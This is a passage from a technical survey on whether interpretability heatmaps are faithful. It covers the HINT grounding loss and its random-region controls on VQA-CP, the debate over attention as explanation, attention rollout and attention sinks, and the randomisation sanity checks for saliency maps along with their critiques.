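A later method instead rewards the network for attending to the right places. Networks for visual question answering tend to answer from the question alone, for example by calling bananas "yellow" whatever the image shows. In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues tried to correct this with records of where people look. Earlier researchers had collected these records by showing people blurred photographs and letting them sharpen one area after another until they could answer a question. The records cover about 6% of the training data.

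The method first ranks the regions of a photograph by their importance to people. It then calculates a gradient score $\alpha_r$ for each region, which measures how sensitive the score for the correct answer is to that region's features. The loss is

$$L = \sum_{(r',r)\in S} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r| + \lambda L_{\text{task}},$$

where $S$ contains every pair of regions that the network ranks in the opposite order from people. Suppose that people needed the bat more than the crowd to see whether a player hit the ball. If the network's scores are 0.2 for the bat and 0.5 for the crowd, this pair adds 0.3 to the loss.

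HINT raised accuracy from 39.49% to 46.73% on VQA-CP, a dataset in which the common answers differ between training and test. For example, the usual answer to "what sport" questions might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test, so a network that has memorised the usual answers does badly.

Selvaraju and colleagues also tried applying the same ranking loss to the network's attention weights. This left accuracy at 39.37%, so supervising attention did nothing to reduce language bias. They attribute this to the attention step coming before the layers that choose the answer, which can receive the right region and still not use it. As a check, they removed regions one at a time and ranked them by the effect on the answer. This ranking had a correlation of only 0.10 with the attention weights, compared with 0.48 for the gradient scores.

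The HINT paper concludes that its method makes the network right for the right reasons, but some of its results don't fit that conclusion well. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 45% to 67%, while accuracy on questions that ask for a number fell slightly, from 12.0% to 10.6%. A network that had learned to look at the right objects ought to count them better. The correlation between the network's gradient scores and the human rankings on test pictures rose only from 0.007 to 0.06, a small change to explain a seven-point gain in overall accuracy.

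### Irrelevant regions work just as well

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran the missing control experiment. They trained HINT with the human rankings reversed, so the network had to be most sensitive to the regions people found least useful. They also tried random rankings, including ones that changed after every pass through the data. They did the same with SCR, a related method that penalises a network if the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one.

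The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The last column is for VQAv2, the ordinary version of the data, where the most common answers are the same in training and test.

| Method | Regions it favours | VQA-CP, training | VQA-CP, test | VQAv2, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | – | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT | Relevant | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT | Irrelevant | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
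| HINT | Random, changing | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 |
| SCR | Relevant | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR | Irrelevant | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| SCR | Random, changing | 69.6 | 49.2 | 61.5 |
| Penalty on all answers | None | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

The gain on VQA-CP is the same whichever regions the network learns to favour. The version trained to favour relevant regions and the other versions get the same questions right or wrong about 90% of the time. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra losses help by disturbing what the network has learned about usual answers. Accuracy falls on the training questions and also on VQAv2, where knowing the usual answers helps. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small improvement on the ordinary data, but Shrestha and colleagues found that this depends on tuning with the whole training set, not just the part with human records.

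The last row of the table tests their argument directly. The loss there is

$$L = \text{BCE}(P, A) + \text{BCE}(P, 0),$$

where BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, $P$ holds the network's scores for all possible answers, and $A$ marks the correct ones. The second term punishes the network for giving any answer a high score, right or wrong. It contains no information about the picture, and applying it to 1% of the training data was enough to match HINT.

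Networks trained on regions that people ranked as relevant had somewhat better heatmaps than those trained on other regions. But even with HINT, the most influential region was outside the three most relevant ones for 70% of the correct answers. The extra loss directly trains for better heatmaps, but the small improvement in them had no visible effect on the VQA-CP score.

### What a successful repair proves

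A repair supports a diagnosis only if repairs that ignore the diagnosis work less well. The diagnosis behind HINT was that the network relied on usual answers and that it failed because it looked at the wrong regions. The results on VQA-CP are consistent with the first part, since everything that disturbed those answers helped. They don't support the second, because favouring the wrong regions helped just as much. Similarly, most of Equalizer's improvement in the captioning study in an earlier section came from a loss that did not use the person's location.

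In another example, Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT to detect toxic comments without being misled by mentions of race, religion or sexuality. Before retraining, its accuracy on the group of comments where it did worst was 59.0%. Retraining with UNMASK's patterns, which cover most of these identities, raised this to 71.8%. A simple list of words associated with toxicity contained only insults, but using it still raised the average to 64.8%, though results varied widely between runs. With a different retraining method, the list of insults worked better than UNMASK's patterns, at 69.3% against 66.0%. If someone had tried only the list of insults, the improvement would have seemed to confirm that insults were the problem.

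Chen and colleagues retrained the last layer of their ResNet50 on a mixture of real and generated faces. Its accuracy on held-back generated faces rose from 93.5% to 100%, while its accuracy on real photographs stayed at 99.7%. The held-back faces came from the same generator and the same kinds of edit, so the network may just have learned to handle such pictures. A better check would repeat the original intervention after the retraining, on pictures that weren't used in it. If eyebrow height used to affect the network's answer, it should now affect it less.

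A narrower repair is easier to interpret. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, change the weights of a single layer, using pairs of pictures that are identical except for the cue. Let $k^*$ be the features that the layer receives when the cue is present, and $W$ its weights. The new weights are

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top,$$

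where $C$ summarises the features that the layer normally receives, and the vector $\Lambda$ is chosen so that the cue now produces the same response as the clean picture. For any other features $k$, the response changes by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k$, which is close to zero if $k$ has little in common with the cue. To decide which layer to edit, Yang and colleagues use Integrated Gradients with the corrupted picture as the baseline, and they report that a single clean picture can be enough.

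If such an edit removes the errors on new pictures with the cue and doesn't change other predictions, that is good evidence that the response to the cue caused the errors. General retraining can't show this, because it changes everything at once. But the edit requires a copy of the picture without the cue, so somebody must already have identified the cue.

If retraining fails to fix a problem, that is only weak evidence that the problem was misdiagnosed. On VQA-CP, the network was relying on common answers, but supervising its attention didn't help because later layers could ignore the part of the network that the training changed.

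## Experiments on attention weights

If later layers can ignore what the attention step passes on, an attention map may not show what the network uses. In 2019, several researchers tested this on text classifiers, where the attention step is easy to isolate. In a typical classifier, an encoder turns each word into a vector, and a final layer makes a prediction from the attention-weighted average of the vectors. People often displayed the weights as a heatmap, assuming the words with large weights were responsible for the prediction.

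### Comparing attention with other scores

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained networks with attention to classify texts such as film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, to answer questions about a passage, and to decide whether one sentence implies another. Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions, so the vector for each word can contain information about every other word. They also tried a convolutional encoder and a simple one that processes each word on its own.

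They reasoned that if attention weights show importance, the weights should agree with other measures of importance. They compared them with two, the gradient and the change in the output when a word is left out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of the pairs and disagree on 30%. The table gives averages for some of the tasks, with a range where the classes differ.

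| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, word-by-word encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

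With the BiLSTM, attention agrees only weakly with either measure. The higher figures in the last column are partly a matter of arithmetic. Let $h_j$ be the encoder's vector at position $j$, $a_j$ its attention weight and $\theta$ the weights of the final layer. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, so the score $s$ and its gradient for word $x_i$ are

$$s = \theta^\top \sum_j a_j h_j, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j a_j\, \theta^\top \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

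If the encoder processes each word on its own, only the term with $j = i$ remains, so the gradient for word $i$ contains the attention weight $a_i$ as a factor, and the two must agree to some extent. In a BiLSTM, word $i$ affects the vectors at every position, so its gradient depends on all the weights. The low correlations therefore suggest that the encoder has spread information across positions before the attention step.

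Rankings of the many unimportant words in a text are mostly noise, which also lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but point out that the same noise should lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. Those two generally agreed considerably better than attention and leave-one-out did, except on the sentence pairs. Neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are a gold standard, as they also say, so the results show a disagreement but not which side is wrong.

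### Different weights with the same prediction

Jain and Wallace also changed the weights directly. They left the encoder's vectors alone, shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. In every dataset, they found many texts where one word had a large weight but shuffling hardly changed the output. In one negative film review, "waste" had a large weight, but shuffling changed the output by a median of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The main exception was detecting diabetes, where shuffling often changed a positive prediction a lot, probably because a few words in the medical summary clearly indicate the diagnosis.

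Next, Jain and Wallace searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. For the same review, they found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same output of 0.01. They argue that if both heatmaps go with the same prediction, neither can be called the explanation for it.

This can happen when the vectors at different positions are similar. Suppose a text has three words, and the vectors at their positions would give scores of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 if each had all the weight. Any weighted average lies between 2.9 and 3.1, so the probability of a positive review lies between 0.948 and 0.957 whatever the weights are. Bastings and Filippova report that other researchers have found the vectors at different positions of an LSTM to be very similar. In such a network, the attention step has little influence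 on the prediction, so its weights can't explain much.

### Removing weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) held attention to a lower standard. They tested only whether the weights identify the vectors that matter to the rest of the network, not whether they identify the important words in the original text. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and ran the final layer again. Their networks sorted questions by topic or predicted the star rating of reviews, with five or ten possible answers.

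The first test was to remove one attention weight at a time. The networks in the table below give each sentence one attention weight, and a text usually has ten or fewer sentences. The table shows the percentage of texts for which removing a weight changed the network's decision.

| Dataset | Removing the sentence with the most attention | Removing a random other sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo questions | 9.2 | 1.8 |
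| IMDB reviews | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| Amazon reviews | 10.3 | 5.4 |
| Yelp reviews | 10.4 | 3.4 |

The sentence with the most attention matters more to the network's decision than a random one, so the weights contain some information about importance. But in over 85% of the texts, removing that sentence didn't change the decision. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

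The second test accounts for redundancy by removing items in ranked order, one at a time, until the decision changes. A good ranking should need few removals. Serrano and Smith compared ranking by attention weight with a random order and with ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. Attention usually needed fewer removals than the random order, but the gradient often needed far fewer than attention. In every network with an encoder, the texts on which the gradient needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1.

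The test somewhat favours the gradient, because the gradient estimates the effect of changing an attention weight, and the test measures that effect. The gradient also has a sign, so it can rank the items that support the decision first. Still, a map meant to show importance should do well in such a test.

The encoder made a large difference. With a recurrent encoder that attended to individual words, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of a text's words before the decision changed, even though most of the weight was on a few of them. They had to remove far fewer with a convolutional encoder, which mixes only neighbouring words, and fewer still with no encoder. With no encoder, attention also did about as well as the gradient or better. This fits the explanation above that a recurrent encoder copies the evidence to many positions.

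### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, find the weak correlations convincing but object to the inference from alternative weights. A trained network computes its weights with a component trained together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights for each text separately, without using that component. An average IMDB review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so it isn't surprising that many sets of weights give the same result, but this doesn't show that any network would produce those weights.

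They ran four tests, all on LSTM classifiers with two possible answers:

1. They trained the classifier with equal weights on all positions, to find out whether it needs attention at all.
2. They trained eight copies of the classifier from different random starting points, to measure how much attention maps vary normally.
3. They gave the classifier's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without context, to find out whether the weights help it.
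4. They trained a whole new network to imitate the original's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible.

The table gives F1 scores for the first and third tests. The last four columns are for the simpler network with equal weights, weights it learned itself, the original LSTM's weights, and the imitator's weights.

| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple, equal | Simple, own | Simple, LSTM's | Simple, imitator's |
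|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

With equal attention weights, the LSTM did slightly worse on the SST sentences, and the drop was even smaller on two sets of news texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter set the news tasks aside because a network that does just as well without learned attention can't be used to test whether attention explains predictions. The random restarts also gave very different maps for some diabetes summaries, so the different maps that Jain and Wallace found there are less surprising.

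The simpler network did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. This is evidence, as Wiegreffe and Pinter argue, that attention weights aren't arbitrary. It shows that the LSTM gave high weights to words that are informative about the label, but not that it relied on those words. A person's list of informative words might help the simpler network just as much.

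The fourth test partly supports Jain and Wallace. It measures the difference between two sets of attention weights on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. Networks trained only to imitate the original had weights that differed from the original's by 0.04 to 0.10. When Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained networks to use different weights, they found imitators whose weights differed by 0.41 to 0.51. These had F1 scores about as good as the original's, and their predictions differed from its predictions by less than 0.04 on average. Larger differences in the weights usually made the imitation worse. Jain and Wallace's separate searches therefore exaggerated how freely the weights can vary, but the effect they found was real.

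In three of the four tasks, the imitator's weights were a poor guide for the simpler network. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence against treating them as an equally good explanation. But the imitator they used for the diabetes task had an F1 score of 0.690, compared with 0.775 for the original, so its weights may be poor partly because it is a worse network.

The reply shows that even if other weights would give the same prediction, the original weights may still explain it. The trained imitator doesn't prove that the original map is unfaithful either, since the imitator is a different network and each map could be faithful to its own. The experiments still show that an attention map can't be worked out from a network's behaviour, and that two networks can agree on nearly every text while their maps differ. The reply also doesn't undermine the weak correlations or most of Serrano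 and Smith's results. Serrano and Smith too changed weights from outside the network, but they treated every ranking in the same way, so the objection doesn't explain why attention ranked the vectors worse than the gradient did.

Part of the dispute is about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that if an explanation only has to be plausible, the existence of a second one doesn't count against the first. A heatmap used to find shortcuts, however, has to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the network actually reached its output.

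### The case for attribution methods

Bastings and Filippova argue that researchers who want to know which words mattered should use attribution methods instead of attention. These methods are designed for that purpose, and they usually follow the whole computation from input to output. Attention is easy to extract, but so is the gradient, which takes one line of code and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd to judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients when researchers could simply use the gradients.

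They warn that results from text classification may not carry over to tasks that depend more on attention. In machine translation, replacing the learned weights with equal ones makes the output much worse. But they report that even in translation, attribution methods have matched words with their translations better than attention has.

Bastings and Filippova make a good argument against using attention by default, but it mostly concerns what attribution methods are designed to do. They also note that some of these methods give unreliable results.

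### Highly weighted features that lower the score

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish a word that supports the prediction from one that counts against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this matters. They removed the feature with the largest score on a heatmap, as in occlusion, and measured the change in the network's confidence in its original answer. If the feature had a positive score but the network became more confident without it, they called this a violation. To reduce the effect of any one kind of removal, they averaged the results of deleting the feature, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a blank.

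The table shows the percentage of violations. The older networks had a single attention step and covered six kinds of task. The two transformers answered questions about images.

| Heatmap | Older attention networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Attention weights | 30.9 | 45.4 |
| Gradient×input | 12.1 | 50.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5 | 41.9 |
| Attention weight × its gradient | 6.9 | 28.7 |

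In the older networks, the most heavily weighted feature counted against the answer almost a third of the time. In the transformers, attention did little better than random scores. Attention still contained some information about how much a feature mattered, because removing the features with the most attention lowered confidence by 0.136 on average, compared with 0.028 for random features.

The test counts every negative $\Delta C$ equally, however small, so some violations involve features that barely matter. The comparison with random scores is therefore more informative than the percentages themselves. The difference between the columns has more than one possible cause, because the transformers did only one kind of task. Liu and colleagues found that violations became more common when they added layers to the older networks, so depth is probably one of the causes.

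Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient helped partly because the gradient supplies a sign. On Yelp reviews, attention weights alone gave 31% violations. Multiplying them by only the sign of the gradient reduced this to 16%, and multiplying by the full gradient reduced it to 2%. But the table also complicates the argument that attribution methods should replace attention, since gradient×input did slightly worse than random scores on the transformers.

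### Many layers and heads

In each layer of a transformer, several attention heads work in parallel, each using its own weights to bring each position information from the others. A residual connection then adds the result to the vector already at that position. After a few layers, each vector mixes information from the whole input, so the weight a late layer gives to a position may have little to do with the word there.

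In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) studied a small transformer with six layers and eight heads. It read the beginning of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicted whether the verb should be singular or plural. It was right 96% of the time, but above the third layer its attention weights were almost the same for every word.

They proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the input, the simpler of which is attention rollout. It averages the heads in each layer to get a matrix $W_l$, where each row holds one position's weights on all the others. It then mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

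$$A_l = \tfrac12 W_l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1 .$$

Each row of $R$ estimates how much of every input word ends up at one position of the last layer.

Suppose a transformer has two layers and makes its prediction from an extra position that represents the sentence. In the second layer, this position puts all its attention on "cabinets". In the first layer, both "cabinets" and the extra position put all their attention on "key". A map of the last layer would highlight only "cabinets". In rollout, half of the extra position's final vector comes from "cabinets" in the layer below and half from its own earlier vector. Both of those vectors are half "key", so the rollout scores are 0.5 for "key", 0.25 for "cabinets" and 0.25 for the extra position.

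Abnar and Zuidema compared these scores with the effect of replacing one word at a time with an unknown-word symbol. In the last layer of the small transformer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for ordinary attention and 0.71 for rollout. However, ordinary attention reached 0.69 in the first layer, before any mixing had taken place. Rollout's good result didn't carry over to DistilBERT, a pretrained transformer that classified film-review sentences. There, the correlation with gradients in the last layer was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for ordinary attention.

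Rollout gives the residual connection the same share in every layer, treats all heads alike, and ignores the contents of the vectors and the layers between the attention steps. Because of these strong simplifications, *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) takes rollout to describe how attention spreads, not how the transformer's internal vectors change.

Rollout also produces the same map whichever answer it is used to explain. If a photograph contains a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" is identical to the map for "cat". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) mentions this limitation, though it defends rollout as closely reflecting how a vision transformer routes information.

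Results on larger models are mixed at best. In Liu and colleagues' tests, rollout had 43.4% violations, slightly fewer than the last layer's attention weights, but removing its top features lowered confidence by only 0.073, about half as much as removing the top features according to those weights. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a model that generates text about images and found strong false highlights on the last two image patches. Rollout's average precision at locating objects was 43.6%, against 65.5% for the paper's own method. That comparison may be a little unfair, since rollout was meant for models in which every position can attend to every other. In most language models, a position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, and Abnar and Zuidema had warned that this would bias rollout towards the beginning of the text.

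### Attention sinks

Large language models have a stronger version of this bias in the form of attention sinks, which are tokens that receive very large attention weights although they carry little relevant content. A token is a word, part of a word, or patch of an image that the model processes as a unit. The most common sink is the first token of a text. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), it gets the largest weight in 98% of the attention heads in LLaMA and other widely used models.

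The usual explanation is that softmax weights must sum to one, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the first token as a convenient place because every later position can attend to it. The model also learns to give it a small value vector, so attending to it adds little to the head's output. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found that in LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the first and eleventh tokens of one text were sinks with much smaller value vectors than other tokens. In some models, further sinks appear only in the middle layers.

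Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on the first token, whose value vector has length 0.05, and a weight of 0.1 on a relevant word, whose value vector has length 2. The first token contributes 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the word contributes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The first token looks nine times as important as the word on an attention map, but the word contributes over four times as much. Rollout doesn't correct this because it multiplies attention weights without using the value vectors.

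Sinks don't depend on what the text is about. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that they appear even in sequences of random tokens. In Llama-2-7B, the weight on the first token starts low and jumps around the second layer, where the length of that token's internal vector also rises sharply.

But a sink may still be useful to the model. In the example above, removing the first token would raise the word's weight from 0.1 to 1 and its contribution from 0.2 to 2, so the output could change a lot. Removing the cow in the three-region example has the same effect. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* cites the idea that sinks keep a model from mixing its tokens too much. *BOS Summary* (2026), an overview of this research, cites an analysis that found that sinks carry global information that affects the output. If that is right, a hot first token may sometimes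 matter, though not because of which word it is.

### Sinks in images

Vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token, have a similar problem. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers*, their sinks are typically patches of background. This makes shortcuts harder to identify, because a hot patch of empty sky looks just like evidence that the model relies on the background. Some designers now add register tokens, which don't correspond to any part of the picture and can act as sinks instead.

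Models that answer questions about pictures usually combine a vision transformer with a language model, which receives the image patches as tokens along with the text. A user can display each patch's attention weight for a given output word. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found that some patches get large weights although they have nothing to do with the word. The internal vectors of these patches have extremely large values in the same few dimensions as the vector of the marker at the beginning of a text. The study therefore attributes the large weights to properties of the patches and not to the word.

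One can therefore recognise sinks without judging whether a patch looks relevant, either by looking for the unusual values inside the model or by comparing maps for several unrelated words and questions. A patch that is hot in all of these maps is probably a sink. *BOS Summary* describes later work that distinguishes sinks inherited from the vision transformer from those that arise in the language model, and that finds a trade-off between representing the whole scene and using precise local evidence. A background sink may thus hold information about the whole picture, so covering that patch could affect the answer even if nothing in that part of the scene matters.

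A map can also highlight the right region when the answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues found many cases in which a question-answering network gave its largest weights to image regions that strongly reduced its confidence in the answer it gave. For example, a network that tends to call all bananas "yellow" may give large weights to green ones, and these may lower its confidence in "yellow" without changing the answer. Someone who saw only the map would conclude that the network had misidentified the bananas' colour, when its mistake was to rely on the usual answer.

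### What a hot region allows a reader to infer

A large attention weight shows only that one vector was weighted heavily in an average at one step. To conclude that the network relied on the corresponding part of the input, a reader has to assume that the vector still mainly describes that part, that it is large enough to affect the average, and that later layers respond to it. The first assumption is reasonable for a text classifier without an encoder, doubtful for one with a recurrent encoder, and usually wrong in the upper layers of a transformer. Even if all three assumptions hold, that part of the input may have lowered the score rather than raised it.

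Cold regions are also hard to interpret, because their information may have reached the output through another position, another layer or a residual connection. Bastings and Filippova report that researchers have trained models to put little attention on the words they rely on, so a map without suspicious regions is not evidence that a model is free of shortcuts.

A hot region is still a reasonable place to start looking, since heavily weighted items mattered more than random ones in Serrano and Smith's tests. But many hot regions will turn out not to matter, as with the driving networks, where most highlighted blobs had no effect on the steering. Changing the region in the input is a better check than changing its attention weight. Zeroing a weight in one layer leaves the information that has already spread to other positions, whereas replacing the word or covering the object changes everything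 the network computes from it.

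## Tests with scrambled networks, and what has been proved about heatmaps

The checks so far change the input or the attention weights and measure the effect on the output. A heatmap can also be tested by replacing all of the network's learned weights with random numbers and seeing whether the heatmap changes. The scrambled network can't recognise anything, so if the heatmap looks the same as before, it can't be showing what the network had learned.

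### Two randomisation tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues built two tests on this idea. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and made a new heatmap after every step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, the large image network that Equalizer also used. In another version of this test, they randomised each layer separately and left the others intact. They compared each new map with the original using several measures, including the rank correlation of the pixel scores and structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch.

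In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network has only memorised its training pictures and does no better than chance on new ones. If its heatmaps look like those of a properly trained network, the heatmaps can't be explaining how the pictures relate to their labels. This test used small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST).

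One of the methods they tested was guided backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that draws unusually sharp pictures. When an ordinary gradient travels backwards through the network, each ReLU blocks it if the ReLU's output was zero. Guided backpropagation also blocks every negative gradient value:

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\;R^{l+1},$$

where $R^{l+1}$ is the signal arriving from the layer above, $f^l$ is the neuron's activation, and each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by a Grad-CAM map to get finer detail.

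| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient×input, Integrated Gradients | Outline stays, signs are scrambled | Outline stays, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly any change | Some change, but most of the digit is still marked |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly any change | – |

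The third row is hard to classify because Integrated Gradients passes or fails depending on whether the map is drawn with its signs. The shape of a bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception had random weights, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high if one ignored the signs of the pixel scores. With the signs included, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because these methods multiply something by the input. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied pictures by random numbers, the shapes were still visible, especially in digits on a black background, where every background pixel stays at zero.

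The result for Grad-CAM also depends on the measure. By SSIM, its maps for Inception stayed about as similar to the original as those of guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM maps are smooth blobs, and a measure of this kind may rate them as similar for that reason alone.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the methods that fail to an edge detector, a standard image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no network at all. They also show why edges appear. Take an untrained network that slides one 3 × 3 filter $w$ over the picture, applies a ReLU, and adds up the results. Its gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

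$$\sum_{k,l} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl},$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In an even patch of sky, the neighbouring ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same value. The pattern differs at an edge, and so does the gradient. The network therefore draws outlines without having learned anything, and people tend to find outlines of the main object convincing.

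### Objections to the tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of pictures confounds the first test. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A heatmap of a trained network ought to mark the digit, and a heatmap of a random network may well mark it too, because the filters have nothing else to respond to. The two maps are then similar even if the method is sensitive to the network.

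They therefore designed tasks for which the correct map is known and should differ from that of a random network. In one, they put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on the photograph from a fixed group of five classes, which included espresso. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 to about 77% accuracy on this task. Guided backpropagation and the input gradient both passed this version of the test, marking both photographs for a random network and for the network before fine-tuning, but only the espresso afterwards.

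That result shows that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, which Adebayo and colleagues' results seemed to rule out. It doesn't show that the maps differ by class, because Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks. A map could change between networks and still look the same for every class within one network.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. (Binder and several of his co-authors helped develop LRP, which does badly in such rankings.) They found that guided backpropagation and several kinds of LRP had worse randomisation scores than the input gradient, gradient×input and Integrated Gradients, but did much better in a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, in which they blurred the highest-scoring regions of each picture and measured how far the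 network's output fell.

Part of the explanation is that the randomisation test rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent random noise, the covariance is zero and the similarity is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Input gradients in deep ReLU networks look rather like noise, so this probably accounts for some of their success.

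Scrambling the upper layers also changes a network less than one might expect. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map must leave the lake blank before and after scrambling. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups have the same number of neurons, and every activation in one group is at least ten times every activation in the other. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the chance that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3% when the weights are random.

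Skip connections (also called residual connections) make the problem worse. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals. The LRP maps barely changed, as a faithful method's maps should when the network's behaviour barely changes.

The deletion results are not decisive either. In most ImageNet pictures, blurring the main object lowers the score whatever the network relies on, so any method that outlines objects should do fairly well, perhaps even an edge detector. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that deletion tests are imperfect because they use unnatural pictures, but point out that the randomisation test uses unnatural networks, which nobody would deploy.

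### Passing is necessary but not sufficient

The randomisation test can detect a heatmap that doesn't depend on the network's weights, but it can't establish that a heatmap depends on them in the right way. For example, a method could ignore the picture and fill the map with random numbers, using the weights to seed its random number generator. Changing a single weight would then produce a completely different map, so the method would get a near-perfect score even though its maps would be worthless.

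Researchers still sometimes conclude too much from the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs it on a new vision transformer, finds low similarity between the heatmaps before and after the weights are randomised, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Low similarity supports only the weaker conclusion that the heatmaps depend on the weights.

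Passing this test is necessary for a faithful method only if randomising the layer changes what the output depends on, which isn't guaranteed. Before rejecting a method because its maps stay the same, one should check that the network's outputs changed and that the picture contained something else for a map to mark.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect on a map, not to compare methods that pass. They also suggest leaving out the pixels that the untouched layers ignore and excluding the part of the map that arrives through skip connections. Both changes would have to be adapted to each network design, so the test would lose much of its simplicity. Yona and Greenfeld's approach of building tasks with a known answer is more promising, and the experiments with planted shortcuts in the next section develop it much further.

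### Shifting the input

The randomisation tests check whether changing the network changes the map. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues did roughly the opposite. They added a constant to the input data in a way that did not affect the model's predictions, and many attribution methods produced different maps.

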